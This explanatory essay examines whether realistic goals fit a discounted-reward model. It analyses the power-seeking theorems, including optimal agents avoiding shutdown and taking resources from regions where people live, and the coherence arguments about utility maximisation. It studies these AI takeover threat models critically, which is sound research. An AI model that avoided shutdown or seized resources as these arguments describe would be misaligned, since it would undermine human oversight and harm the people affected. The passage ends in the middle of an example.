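# Can realistic goal pursuit be modelled as maximising a discounted sum of reward over world states?

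## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises a discounted sum over states?

The discounted-sum model describes goal pursuit mathematically. It assigns a number to every possible state of the world, gives less weight to states further in the future, and adds up the weighted numbers. An agent fits the model if it chooses actions that maximise the expected total. Economists have used a version of the model since the 1930s to study saving and spending. It is also the usual objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and it underlies a family of theorems according to which seeking power is worthwhile for most goals. The model combines several separate assumptions, and an agent can satisfy some of them but not others.

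### The formula

A state is a complete description of the world, or of the part of it under study, at one moment. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the state changes, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to some point. Different histories can end in the same state, as when two chess games reach the same position by different moves.

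Most of the mathematics assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the present action. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the state in such a process as information that is enough to predict the next reward and the next state. In chess, for example, the state must include whether the king has moved as well as where the pieces are, because a king that has moved may not castle. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the assumption loses no generality, since one can always enlarge the state until it contains the whole past. The agent may not see the state, however. Someone walking through a maze sees only the stretch in front, and two corridors can look alike, so the walker has to act on probabilities about which corridor this is.

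Reward, or R(s), is the number that the model attaches to a state s. It need not be a signal that the agent receives, or anything that the agent wants; a biologist could write down a reward function for a bacterium. Many authors attach reward to a step instead, meaning a state together with the action that the agent takes there, or a transition from one state to the next. A reward that depends on the latest step alone, and not on what came before it, is a Markov reward. The last ingredient is the discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which the model multiplies reward once for each step of delay. The value of a policy is then

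E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗR(sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and E is the expectation, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. An agent maximises a discounted sum over states if it follows a policy for which this quantity is at least as high as for any other policy available to it.

Murphy says the discount factor serves two purposes. It keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would expect to last about ten steps and an agent with γ = 0.5 about two. Economists usually use a discount rate ρ (rho), where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per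 cent per step, and a factor of 0.5 to a rate of 100 per cent.

### Two roads

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Road A leads at once to a state worth 1, where the agent stays forever. Road B leads through three states worth nothing and then to a state worth 2, where the agent again stays forever. Counting from the first step after the fork, the two roads have these values:

A: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

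B: 0 + 0 + 0 + 2γ³ + 2γ⁴ + … = 2γ³/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, A is worth 10 and B is worth 14.58, so the agent takes B. At γ = 0.5, A is worth 2 and B is worth 0.5, so it takes A. The values are equal when 2γ³ = 1, so the choice switches at γ ≈ 0.79. The roads and rewards are the same in every case, so an observer who knew them but not γ could not predict the choice.

Working backwards gives the same figures. With γ = 0.9, the last state on road B is worth 2 plus 0.9 times its own value, which makes 20. The empty state before it is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, the one before that 16.2, and the first 14.58. This calculation uses Bellman's equation, in which the value of a state under the best policy is its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the best available continuation. The equation makes it unnecessary to compare every possible future one at a time.

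Now suppose road B yields no reward half the time. At γ = 0.9, its expected value drops to 7.29, so the agent should take A. B is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 69 per cent.

The model also has to specify how much better one state is than another, because a ranking from worst to best doesn't determine which road the agent chooses. If B is still certain but its last state is worth 1.2 instead of 2, the agent still ranks that state above the one on road A, and both above the empty states. But B is now worth 8.75, which is less than A, so the agent chooses A.

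### Where the formula came from

The economist Paul Samuelson published the first modern version of the formula in 1937, with an integral over continuous time in place of the sum. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted to measure how much better off a person is with one income than with another. He hoped to infer this from how people spread their spending over time, and discounting was a step in that procedure. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such an integral. The use of expected value came from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that an agent whose choices among gambles obey a few axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Richard Bellman's 1957 work is the standard source for the Markov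 decision process and its solution. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton made the strongest claim for the approach, the reward hypothesis. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), it holds that we can understand every goal or purpose as an attempt to make the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)" as large as possible.

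Someone can accept Sutton's hypothesis without accepting the discounted-sum model with a constant γ, because his sentence mentions neither states nor a discount. Bowling and colleagues therefore allow the discount to differ from one transition to the next, with a constant γ as a special case. The word "received" also leaves open whether the agent can compute the reward from its own observations or whether the reward expresses what an outside designer wants the agent to pursue.

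### Six assumptions

The formula contains at least six assumptions:

1. One scale ranks everything. Any two futures have values, so one is better or they are exactly equal.
2. The scale attaches to states. How the agent got there makes no difference to what a state is worth.
3. Values add over time. The worth of a future is the discounted total of its parts.
4. The discount is constant. Each extra step of delay costs the same fraction.
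5. The agent maximises. No policy open to it would do better.
6. The function stays fixed across contexts. The same R and the same γ apply whatever the situation and whatever the options.

An agent that scores every option on a single scale must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them, so the model can't represent an agent that finds them incomparable. Abel and colleagues ask how one would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same units, and some philosophers doubt that happiness and justice have a common measure.

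The second and third assumptions are easy to confuse. The second concerns the value of a single step, and the third concerns how those values combine. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economists' version, gives an example of each. If the value of a meal depends only on the meal, then having eaten Italian last night should not affect a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. If values add, then a person should have no preference between a level life and a roller-coaster life with the same discounted total. If last night's dinner does affect the choice, we can include it in tonight's state. We could account for a preference between the two lives in the same way, but the state would then have to include a running record of how well things had gone so far, which would make it more like a history.

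Sometimes a state contains too little information to tell whether an agent has achieved its goal. Murphy gives the example of shearing a sheep for wool in the video game Minecraft. A single snapshot of the game, or even two successive ones, may not be enough to tell whether the player has done it. The researchers who trained an agent on such goals scored it on a run of recent frames instead.

If the discount factor γ is constant, postponing two rewards by the same amount of time multiplies both values by the same number, so it can never reverse the preference between them. Frederick and colleagues describe a person who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would also rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. No constant γ allows both preferences if the value of the money does not change with the date.

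Discounting at a constant rate is different from keeping the function fixed. Suppose an agent sets out on road B with γ = 0.9, and after one step its γ changes to 0.5. It discounts at a constant rate both before and after the change. But what remains of road B is now worth 1, and road A, if the agent can still get back to it, is worth 2. The agent turns back, having gained nothing from its first step. Keeping the function fixed also requires more than a fixed γ. Tastes change with age, and an agent might value the same state differently when it is described in other words or when a third option is added. It might also discount bananas at one rate and holidays at another, in which case it would have no single discount factor.

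Maximising is perhaps the most demanding of the six. The agent has to judge each new offer by its effect on everything that follows. Someone offered the chance to give up $5,000 today for $10,000 in five years would have to work out a new lifetime spending plan before answering. Frederick and colleagues find this attractive as an ideal but doubt that people can do it. A computer can do it exactly in a small Markov decision process with known probabilities, but when the agent cannot observe the state, Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable". Abel and colleagues take a weaker reading of the assumption from the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which a learning agent is always trying to increase its reward, whether or not it ever reaches the maximum. An agent with γ = 0.9 that takes road A because it has never explored road B may well be trying to increase its reward,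 but it is not maximising, so a theorem about optimal policies does not apply to it without further argument.

### Description, mechanism and norm

Even with all six assumptions stated, "this agent maximises a discounted sum" can mean three things. As a description of behaviour, it means that the agent acts as a maximiser would. As a claim about mechanism, it means that something inside the agent represents rewards, estimates the sum and selects actions accordingly. As a norm, it means that a rational agent ought to choose this way.

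The descriptive reading has a precedent in physics. Samuelson (1970) observed in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, that a falling apple follows the path that minimises a certain integral, and that nobody concludes from this that the apple deliberates. The minimum principle is useful because it describes behaviour compactly. He gave the example of a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. Its demand for each input depends on all ninety-nine prices, but if the firm maximises profit, one revenue function generates all of these demands. Assuming that the firm maximises profit also allows predictions about cases without any data. If a higher price for fertiliser makes the firm buy more caviar, then a higher price for caviar must make it buy more fertiliser.

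Samuelson also explained how the descriptive reading can become empty. Some earlier economists claimed that people maximise satisfaction, and when asked what satisfaction was, replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Their claim then amounts to saying that people do what they do. The as-if claim is worth making when it rules out some behaviour in advance, as the claim about fertiliser and caviar does. Sutton also seems to favour a descriptive reading of goals. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 post in which Sutton, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour.

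In reinforcement learning, engineers can produce the same behaviour with different mechanisms. In the model-based methods that Murphy surveys, the agent learns how states lead to one another and what they are worth, and computes its policy from that. Other methods adjust the policy directly during training, and the result can be just a rule from states to actions. At the fork, with γ = 0.9, both agents may take road B every time, but only the first contains anything like the number 14.58. If both are told that the last state on B is now worth 1.2, the first can recompute and switch to A, while the second has no value to revise and keeps taking B until someone trains it further. Samuelson left the question of mechanism open for human beings in 1937. On Fievet's reading, Samuelson's discounted utilities are primarily something in the economist's mind, and may or may not also correspond to something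 in the spender's.

He rejected the normative reading more firmly, disavowing any link between his utility and human welfare. Frederick and colleagues report that economists still adopted the formula as a standard for public policy, and attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. The best argument they find for discounting one's own future at all comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argues that a person's present hopes, plans and attachments survive less and less into the distant future, and that if less of what matters carries over, it cannot be irrational to care less. This argument supports some kind of discounting, but not necessarily a constant γ, because the connection between earlier and later selves may not weaken by the same fraction every year.

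Evidence against one reading can leave the others standing. The person who reverses a preference between $100 and $110 is a counterexample to the description, but a defender of the norm can reply that the person is mistaken. If neuroscientists found no stored reward function in an animal, the animal might still behave as if it had one. And a proof that rationality permits incomparable options would not show that any particular machine has them. But evidence against one reading sometimes bears on another. Frederick and colleagues point out that people who violate the discounting model often do not regard their choices as errors, even on reflection, whereas many who violate expected utility theory do. This is some evidence against the norm, at least for anyone who counts considered judgement as evidence about what is rational.

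Forecasting is the most demanding use of the as-if description. The description can predict what an agent will do with new options only if it holds in situations that nobody has yet observed, and a good fit to past behaviour doesn't guarantee this. Knowing the mechanism that produces the behaviour can help. A norm that agents should maximise a discounted sum helps only if we also assume that sufficiently capable agents come to follow it.

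## How do the power-seeking results use this model?

The argument that most goals favour seeking power is older than the theorems about it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to stay in working order, because there would be fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it, and similar reasons to keep its goal unchanged and to gather resources.

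Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis infers what agents will do from what would help to achieve a goal. The formal results make this step by assuming that the agent always does whatever best achieves its goal, which is given as a single function from the start. Omohundro instead argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, because realistic goals conflict. His example, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess program that should also play checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each game.

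### An agent that gathers resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Some actions require particular resources, and actions can use resources up or produce new ones. A resource may be energy or matter, but also a technology or the means of reaching a distant region. After some number of steps the agent halts, and its utility is

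U = U₁(final state of region 1) + U₂(final state of region 2) + …

This model adds values across regions instead of taking a discounted sum over time, and it gives no value to the states that the universe passes through on the way. Like the discounted-sum model, it values states on a single scale with a function that never changes, and it assumes that the agent picks the best strategy available.

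Suppose people live in one of the regions and the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so every state of that region has the same utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when the agent will still take resources from the region. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan within a region that produces new resources and leaves the agent with no permanent loss of resources, such as building solar panels that recover the energy used to build them. If a cheap lunch does not interfere with the agent's best strategy elsewhere, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This result is weak because another optimal strategy may leave the region untouched. But if the new resources also allow the agent to do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes some resources from the region.

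The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 13 with them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region as long as the region's best and worst states differ by less than 3 in utility.

The paper also analyses a toy universe made of cells that each contain a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If it gives one region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it sets cells there to 1 and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. The paper concludes that people living in the region would probably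 not get what they want in either case, assuming their preferences are independent of the agent's. It also concludes that such an agent would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from taking things by force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that extra resources can only add to what the agent can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also grant that exact maximisation would require near-omniscience, and that their agent is outside its environment, so the model can represent the agent's death only by a special rule. The theorems show what follows if resources are useful to a given agent, but not for what share of possible goals resources are useful.

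### A policy as a list of visits

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the phrase "a wide range of goals" precise without building resources into the model. They start with a Markov decision process that has finitely many states and actions but no rewards. Then they ask which actions are optimal as the reward function varies.

To do this they separate what the agent can do from what it values. For each policy, they record how often the agent will visit each state, multiplying a visit by γ for each step of delay. This record is the policy's discounted visit distribution:

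f = E[ e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + … ]

Here e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. In the two-road example, with γ = 0.9 and counting from the first step after the fork, Road A gives 10 discounted visits to its final state. Road B gives 1, 0.9 and 0.81 discounted visits to the three empty states and 7.29 to its final state, which also adds up to 10. The total is always 1/(1 − γ), so a policy can only change how the visits are divided among states.

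If r is the list of rewards, one for each state, then the value of a policy is the product of the two lists:

V = f · r = f(state 1) × R(state 1) + f(state 2) × R(state 2) + …

For road B this is 7.29 × 2 = 14.58, the same figure as before. The visits depend on the environment, the policy and γ but not on the rewards, so we can hold the agent's options fixed and change its goal. Turner and colleagues ignore visit distributions that are not uniquely best for any reward function. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in the one with the higher reward.

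### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In the model, the best value that an agent can obtain from a state measures how well it can achieve one goal from there, so they average this over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy starting from s, and the expectation is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

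Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a permanent shutdown state, V* is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The average of R is 1/2, so the power of shutdown is 1/2. If the agent is instead in a room from which it must go to one of three end states and stay there, an optimal agent goes to the one with the highest reward. The highest of three random rewards is 3/4 on average, so the room's power is 3/4. With only two end states, it would be 2/3.

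One of the paper's examples shows that power also depends on what the agent can do with its options. From a certain state, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring state, from which it must step back. The first state's power at γ = 0.9 is about 0.59. This is less than 2/3 because, when the neighbouring state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

An action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. How much power a state has depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only shutdown, shutdown is the most powerful state. So Turner and colleagues need a way to say that such a distribution is unusual.

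### Counting permutations

The power-seeking results define "most" reward functions by permuting rewards among states. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions produced by these permutations. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make it strictly better as make it strictly worse. Comparisons of power use the same definition, but with orbits of distributions over reward functions.

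Suppose an agent at a starting point can either shut down permanently or enter the room with the three end states. The four permanent states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. To keep the list short, give the starting point and the room a reward of 0 and leave them out of the shuffle. There are then 24 permutations, and each reward falls on shutdown in six of them. At γ = 0.9, counting from the agent's first step, shutdown is worth ten times its own reward and the room nine times the best reward beyond it:

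| Reward on shutdown | Permutations | Value of shutdown | Value of the room | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 40 | 27 | shutdown |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 36 | room |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 36 | room |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 36 | room |

Shutdown is optimal in 6 permutations and the room in 18. Turner and colleagues shuffle rewards over all the states, which here gives 720 permutations of six different numbers. Shutdown has the highest of the four permanent rewards in 180 of them, so when γ is close enough to 1, it is still optimal in a quarter of the permutations.

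The discount factor matters here because the room delays the final reward by a step. At γ = 0.6, a shutdown reward of 3 is worth 7.5, while the room is worth only 6. With the room's own reward still at 0, the count is therefore 12 against 12. To get a result that holds for every γ, Turner and colleagues require a stricter relation between the two sets of options. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states, and leaving the rest unchanged, turns every visit distribution in the second set into one from the first.

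The room does not contain a copy of shutdown in this sense. At γ = 0.9, shutting down gives ten discounted visits to a single state, while entering the room gives one visit to the room and nine to an end state. But if the agent has to pass through an empty corridor before it shuts down, that path gives one visit to the corridor and nine to shutdown. Swapping the corridor with the room, and shutdown with any end state, turns this path into one of the agent's options through the room. The room now contains a copy and two other options, and the count is 18 to 6 for every γ above 0 and below 1.

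Without the corridor, the two sets match only in the limit as γ approaches 1. The single step in the room then makes up a vanishing share of the agent's time, so the comparison depends only on where the agent ends up. This is why the paper's most widely applicable results are about agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

The proof pairs each permutation in which shutdown is strictly better than the room with one in which the room is strictly better. In the version with the corridor, it does this by swapping the reward of shutdown with that of one end state, and the reward of the corridor with that of the room. The agent can then get the value it used to get from shutting down by going to the room instead, because the states on that route now have the rewards that were on the shutdown route. Shutting down now gives it only what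 one of the room's options gave before, which was less, so the room is strictly better. The swap never turns two different permutations into the same one, so at least as many permutations favour the room as favour shutdown.

In the example, we can choose any of three end states for the exchange, so each of the 6 permutations that favour shutdown has three partners that favour the room, which gives the 18. The general theorem guarantees only that at least as many permutations favour the room as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues ask whether a million possible exchanges would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, but leave the question open.

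The exchange requires rewards to belong to states, because it moves the reward for shutdown to an end state regardless of how the agent reached either. If an agent values shutdown only when someone has ordered it, we would have to include the order in the state or attach the reward to the history. Either change alters the set of permutations we count.

Because rewards are added together and the discount is constant, a single list of discounted visits to states can represent a policy. A person who would rather see life improve than decline cares about the order in which rewards arrive, so multiplying a fixed list of discounted visits by rewards doesn't give the value of a future to that person. The exchange might still work, since moving states and rewards together preserves the sequence of rewards, but the copy would have to match whole sequences of states instead of discounted totals.

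The proof also uses the same list of rewards at every step. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 3 and the end states have rewards of 4, 2 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the agent should enter the room, since entering is worth 36 and shutting down is worth 30. But if entering will change its rewards so that it goes to the end state whose present reward is 1, then entering is worth only 9 by its present rewards, and it should shut down. The room's extra options count in its favour only if the agent still has the same goal when it chooses among them.

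An exactly optimal agent is never worse off with more options, because it can ignore all but the best. An agent that knows it will choose among the three end states at random values the room at nine times the average of their rewards. If shutdown has a reward of 3, the others average 2.33 and shutdown is better. If shutdown has a reward of 2, the others average 2.67 and the room is better. Each option is now better in 12 cases, so the tendency to avoid shutdown has disappeared even though the environment and the rewards are the same.

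Turner and colleagues discuss a similar problem in an appendix, using an environment where the agent has an astronomical number of actions to choose from. At one state, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. At a second state, the agent can reach three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. Their definition assigns more power to the second state. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it is better off at the first state. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the policy an agent would actually follow, though their theorems about which actions tend to be optimal concern agents that have found the best policy.

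### What Turner and colleagues proved and what they conjectured

Turner and colleagues proved that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most distributions over reward functions, whatever the discount rate γ. They also proved that if two actions lead to separate parts of an environment, and one part contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the part with the copy is optimal for most reward functions. They call the symmetries these results require "hard-to-satisfy".

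The paper's result about shutdown needs less symmetry but applies to average reward, where γ = 1. For any state in which the agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, provided that other such states are within reach. A robot might still pass through the middle of a room, but it would tend not to stay there for good. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those that don't resemble the game's score.

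Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more power than another at γ = 1 also does so when γ is slightly lower. For the claim about which actions are optimal, the connection between γ = 1 and values just below it is left to future work.

The claim that optimal agents seek power is not true by definition. In an environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With independent, uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, the action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only one third, so for most goals an optimal agent would not take it.

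Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. This claim has attracted the most concern, but the theorems do not establish it. The Markov decision process contains no other agents with goals of their own, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else. Thorstad notes that they offer the conjecture without extended argument. Turner and colleagues also expect their main conclusions to carry over to agents that are less than optimal or see only part of their environment, but they did not prove this either.

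The count does not give the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown, because it treats all permutations of a reward function alike, whereas designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner also doubts how widely the model of the agent applies. He told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective is not necessarily a good model of human goals, except in a sense so broad that it fits any behaviour.

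## Does consistency require an agent to maximise one utility function?

The theorems about power concern agents that rank everything on one scale and choose whatever ranks highest. Many writers on AI expect capable agents to fit this description because they expect such agents to be consistent. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes throw away things it values, and that a sufficiently capable agent would not. The argument draws on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

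### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
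3. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after we mix each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
4. Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever that chance is. Gustafsson (2022) illustrates continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, by describing a person who violates it. This person prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

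If an agent satisfies all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. We can give the apple 1 and the chocolate 0. The axioms guarantee that, for some probability p, the agent is indifferent between a banana and a gamble that gives the apple with probability p and chocolate otherwise. If p is 0.7, the banana gets 0.7. An even chance of a banana or chocolate is then worth 0.35, so the agent must prefer a 40 per cent chance of the apple and a 60 per cent chance of chocolate, which is worth 0.4. We could double all the numbers or add 5 to each, and they would describe the same preferences. No such numbers exist for an agent that violates any of the axioms.

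The outcomes can be anything, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests whole trajectories as an example. For the agent at the fork, the outcomes could be the two roads from beginning to end. The theorem would then yield one number for each road, but it would not divide that number among the states along the way or make it depend on delay. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a discounted sum.

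### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual defence of them is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences is willing to make but that leaves it worse off than if it hadn't traded.

People discussing AI often cite a version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom, and end up with the original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the slice and the penny does strictly better. The loss doesn't require an adversary. Yudkowsky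 repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

Yudkowsky also tries to show where the numbers come from, using the example of a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such improvement is possible, his choices fit a single price for a life, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget. Yudkowsky notes that the administrator need not have any price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, any price in that range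 fits his choices equally well.

This is an argument for the as-if description in the earlier distinction between description, mechanism and norm. Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that people may be unable to spot a very powerful AI's remaining inconsistencies, in which case it would make sense for them to treat it as consistent.

The pizza example has a weakness. Someone who knows all the offers in advance can see where they lead and stop trading. Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that also works on people who plan ahead. Applied to the pizzas, it starts with a person who already has the onion slice and knows that three offers will come, and that accepting one of them ends the series:

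1. Pay a penny and keep the onion slice.
2. Swap the onion slice for pineapple.
3. Swap the onion slice for mushroom.

Working backwards, the person sees that they would take the mushroom slice at the third offer, since they prefer it to onion. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with mushroom, so they would accept pineapple, which they prefer. Refusing the first offer would then leave them with pineapple, so they pay a penny for onion, which they prefer even at that price. They could have kept the onion slice for nothing by refusing every offer. Foresight doesn't help someone with a cycle of preferences, because they can foresee that they won't stick to the plan of refusing.

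### When neither option is better

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles may still have no utility function, because its preferences may be incomplete. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that this possibility undermines the argument from consistency. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention losses or exploitation. Among the results usually cited alongside it, only the complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with maximising utility, and it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

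One reply to the post challenges its title with a short proof that an agent avoids money pumps only if its preferences contain no cycles, and asks why this should not count as a coherence theorem. The proof represents the agent by a function that gives the amount it would pay for any possible swap. Such an agent can compare every pair of options, so the proof assumes completeness, as the reply acknowledges. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that having no cycles is a weaker condition than having a utility function. He and the commenter end up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about how misleading the usual summaries of it are.

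An agent can choose arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them, so the fact that it has to choose something doesn't show that its preferences are complete. Thornley tests for indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the first pot if we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg with the dollar would have higher utility than the album.

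Gaps make a different kind of money pump possible. Let A be the egg, A− the egg plus a one-dollar fine, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−. Its preferences permit both swaps, but it ends up with the egg and a fine when it could have kept the egg alone.

Unlike the person with the pizzas, this agent could have refused either swap without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and concedes that it is not a plausible way to exploit anyone. The agent may stop after the first swap, in which case the exploiter has only traded an album for an egg.

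### A rule about refused options

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will then refuse to swap the album for the egg with the fine. It doesn't prefer the egg with the fine to the album, so refusing doesn't go against its preferences.

Thornley argues that the rule never forces the agent to take something it likes less if the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. If X is worse than A, the rule forbids X and leaves Y. The agent would mind this only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw a choice between two worse options would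 not have turned down A. If the album unexpectedly burns and the agent can choose only between the fined egg and nothing, the rule doesn't help. Thornley's answer is that we should then blame the loss on the agent's lack of information and not on its preferences. Sami Petersen later developed the idea into a formal theory of choice that covers sequences of decisions of any size or complexity.

The rule makes choices depend on history. Imagine two agents with the same preferences, who both own the album and can both swap it for the egg with the fine. One gave up the egg to get the album, and the other inherited the album. The rule forbids the first agent to swap but allows the second to, although they have the same possessions and the same options. The first agent has not closed the gap by acquiring a preference for the album, because an agent with that preference would refuse the swap however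 it had got the album, and would pay at least a little to get the album instead of the fined egg.

Gustafsson rejects this dependence on history. He accepts a principle that he calls decision-tree separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. With its help he constructs a pump for agents with gaps that, unlike the simple one, leaves them no way out. The agent has the egg, and a difference of a dollar or two doesn't settle its choice between egg and album. Four offers come in turn, and accepting one ends the series:

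1. The egg with a fine of one dollar.
2. The egg with a fine of two dollars.
3. The album.
4. The album with a fine of one dollar.

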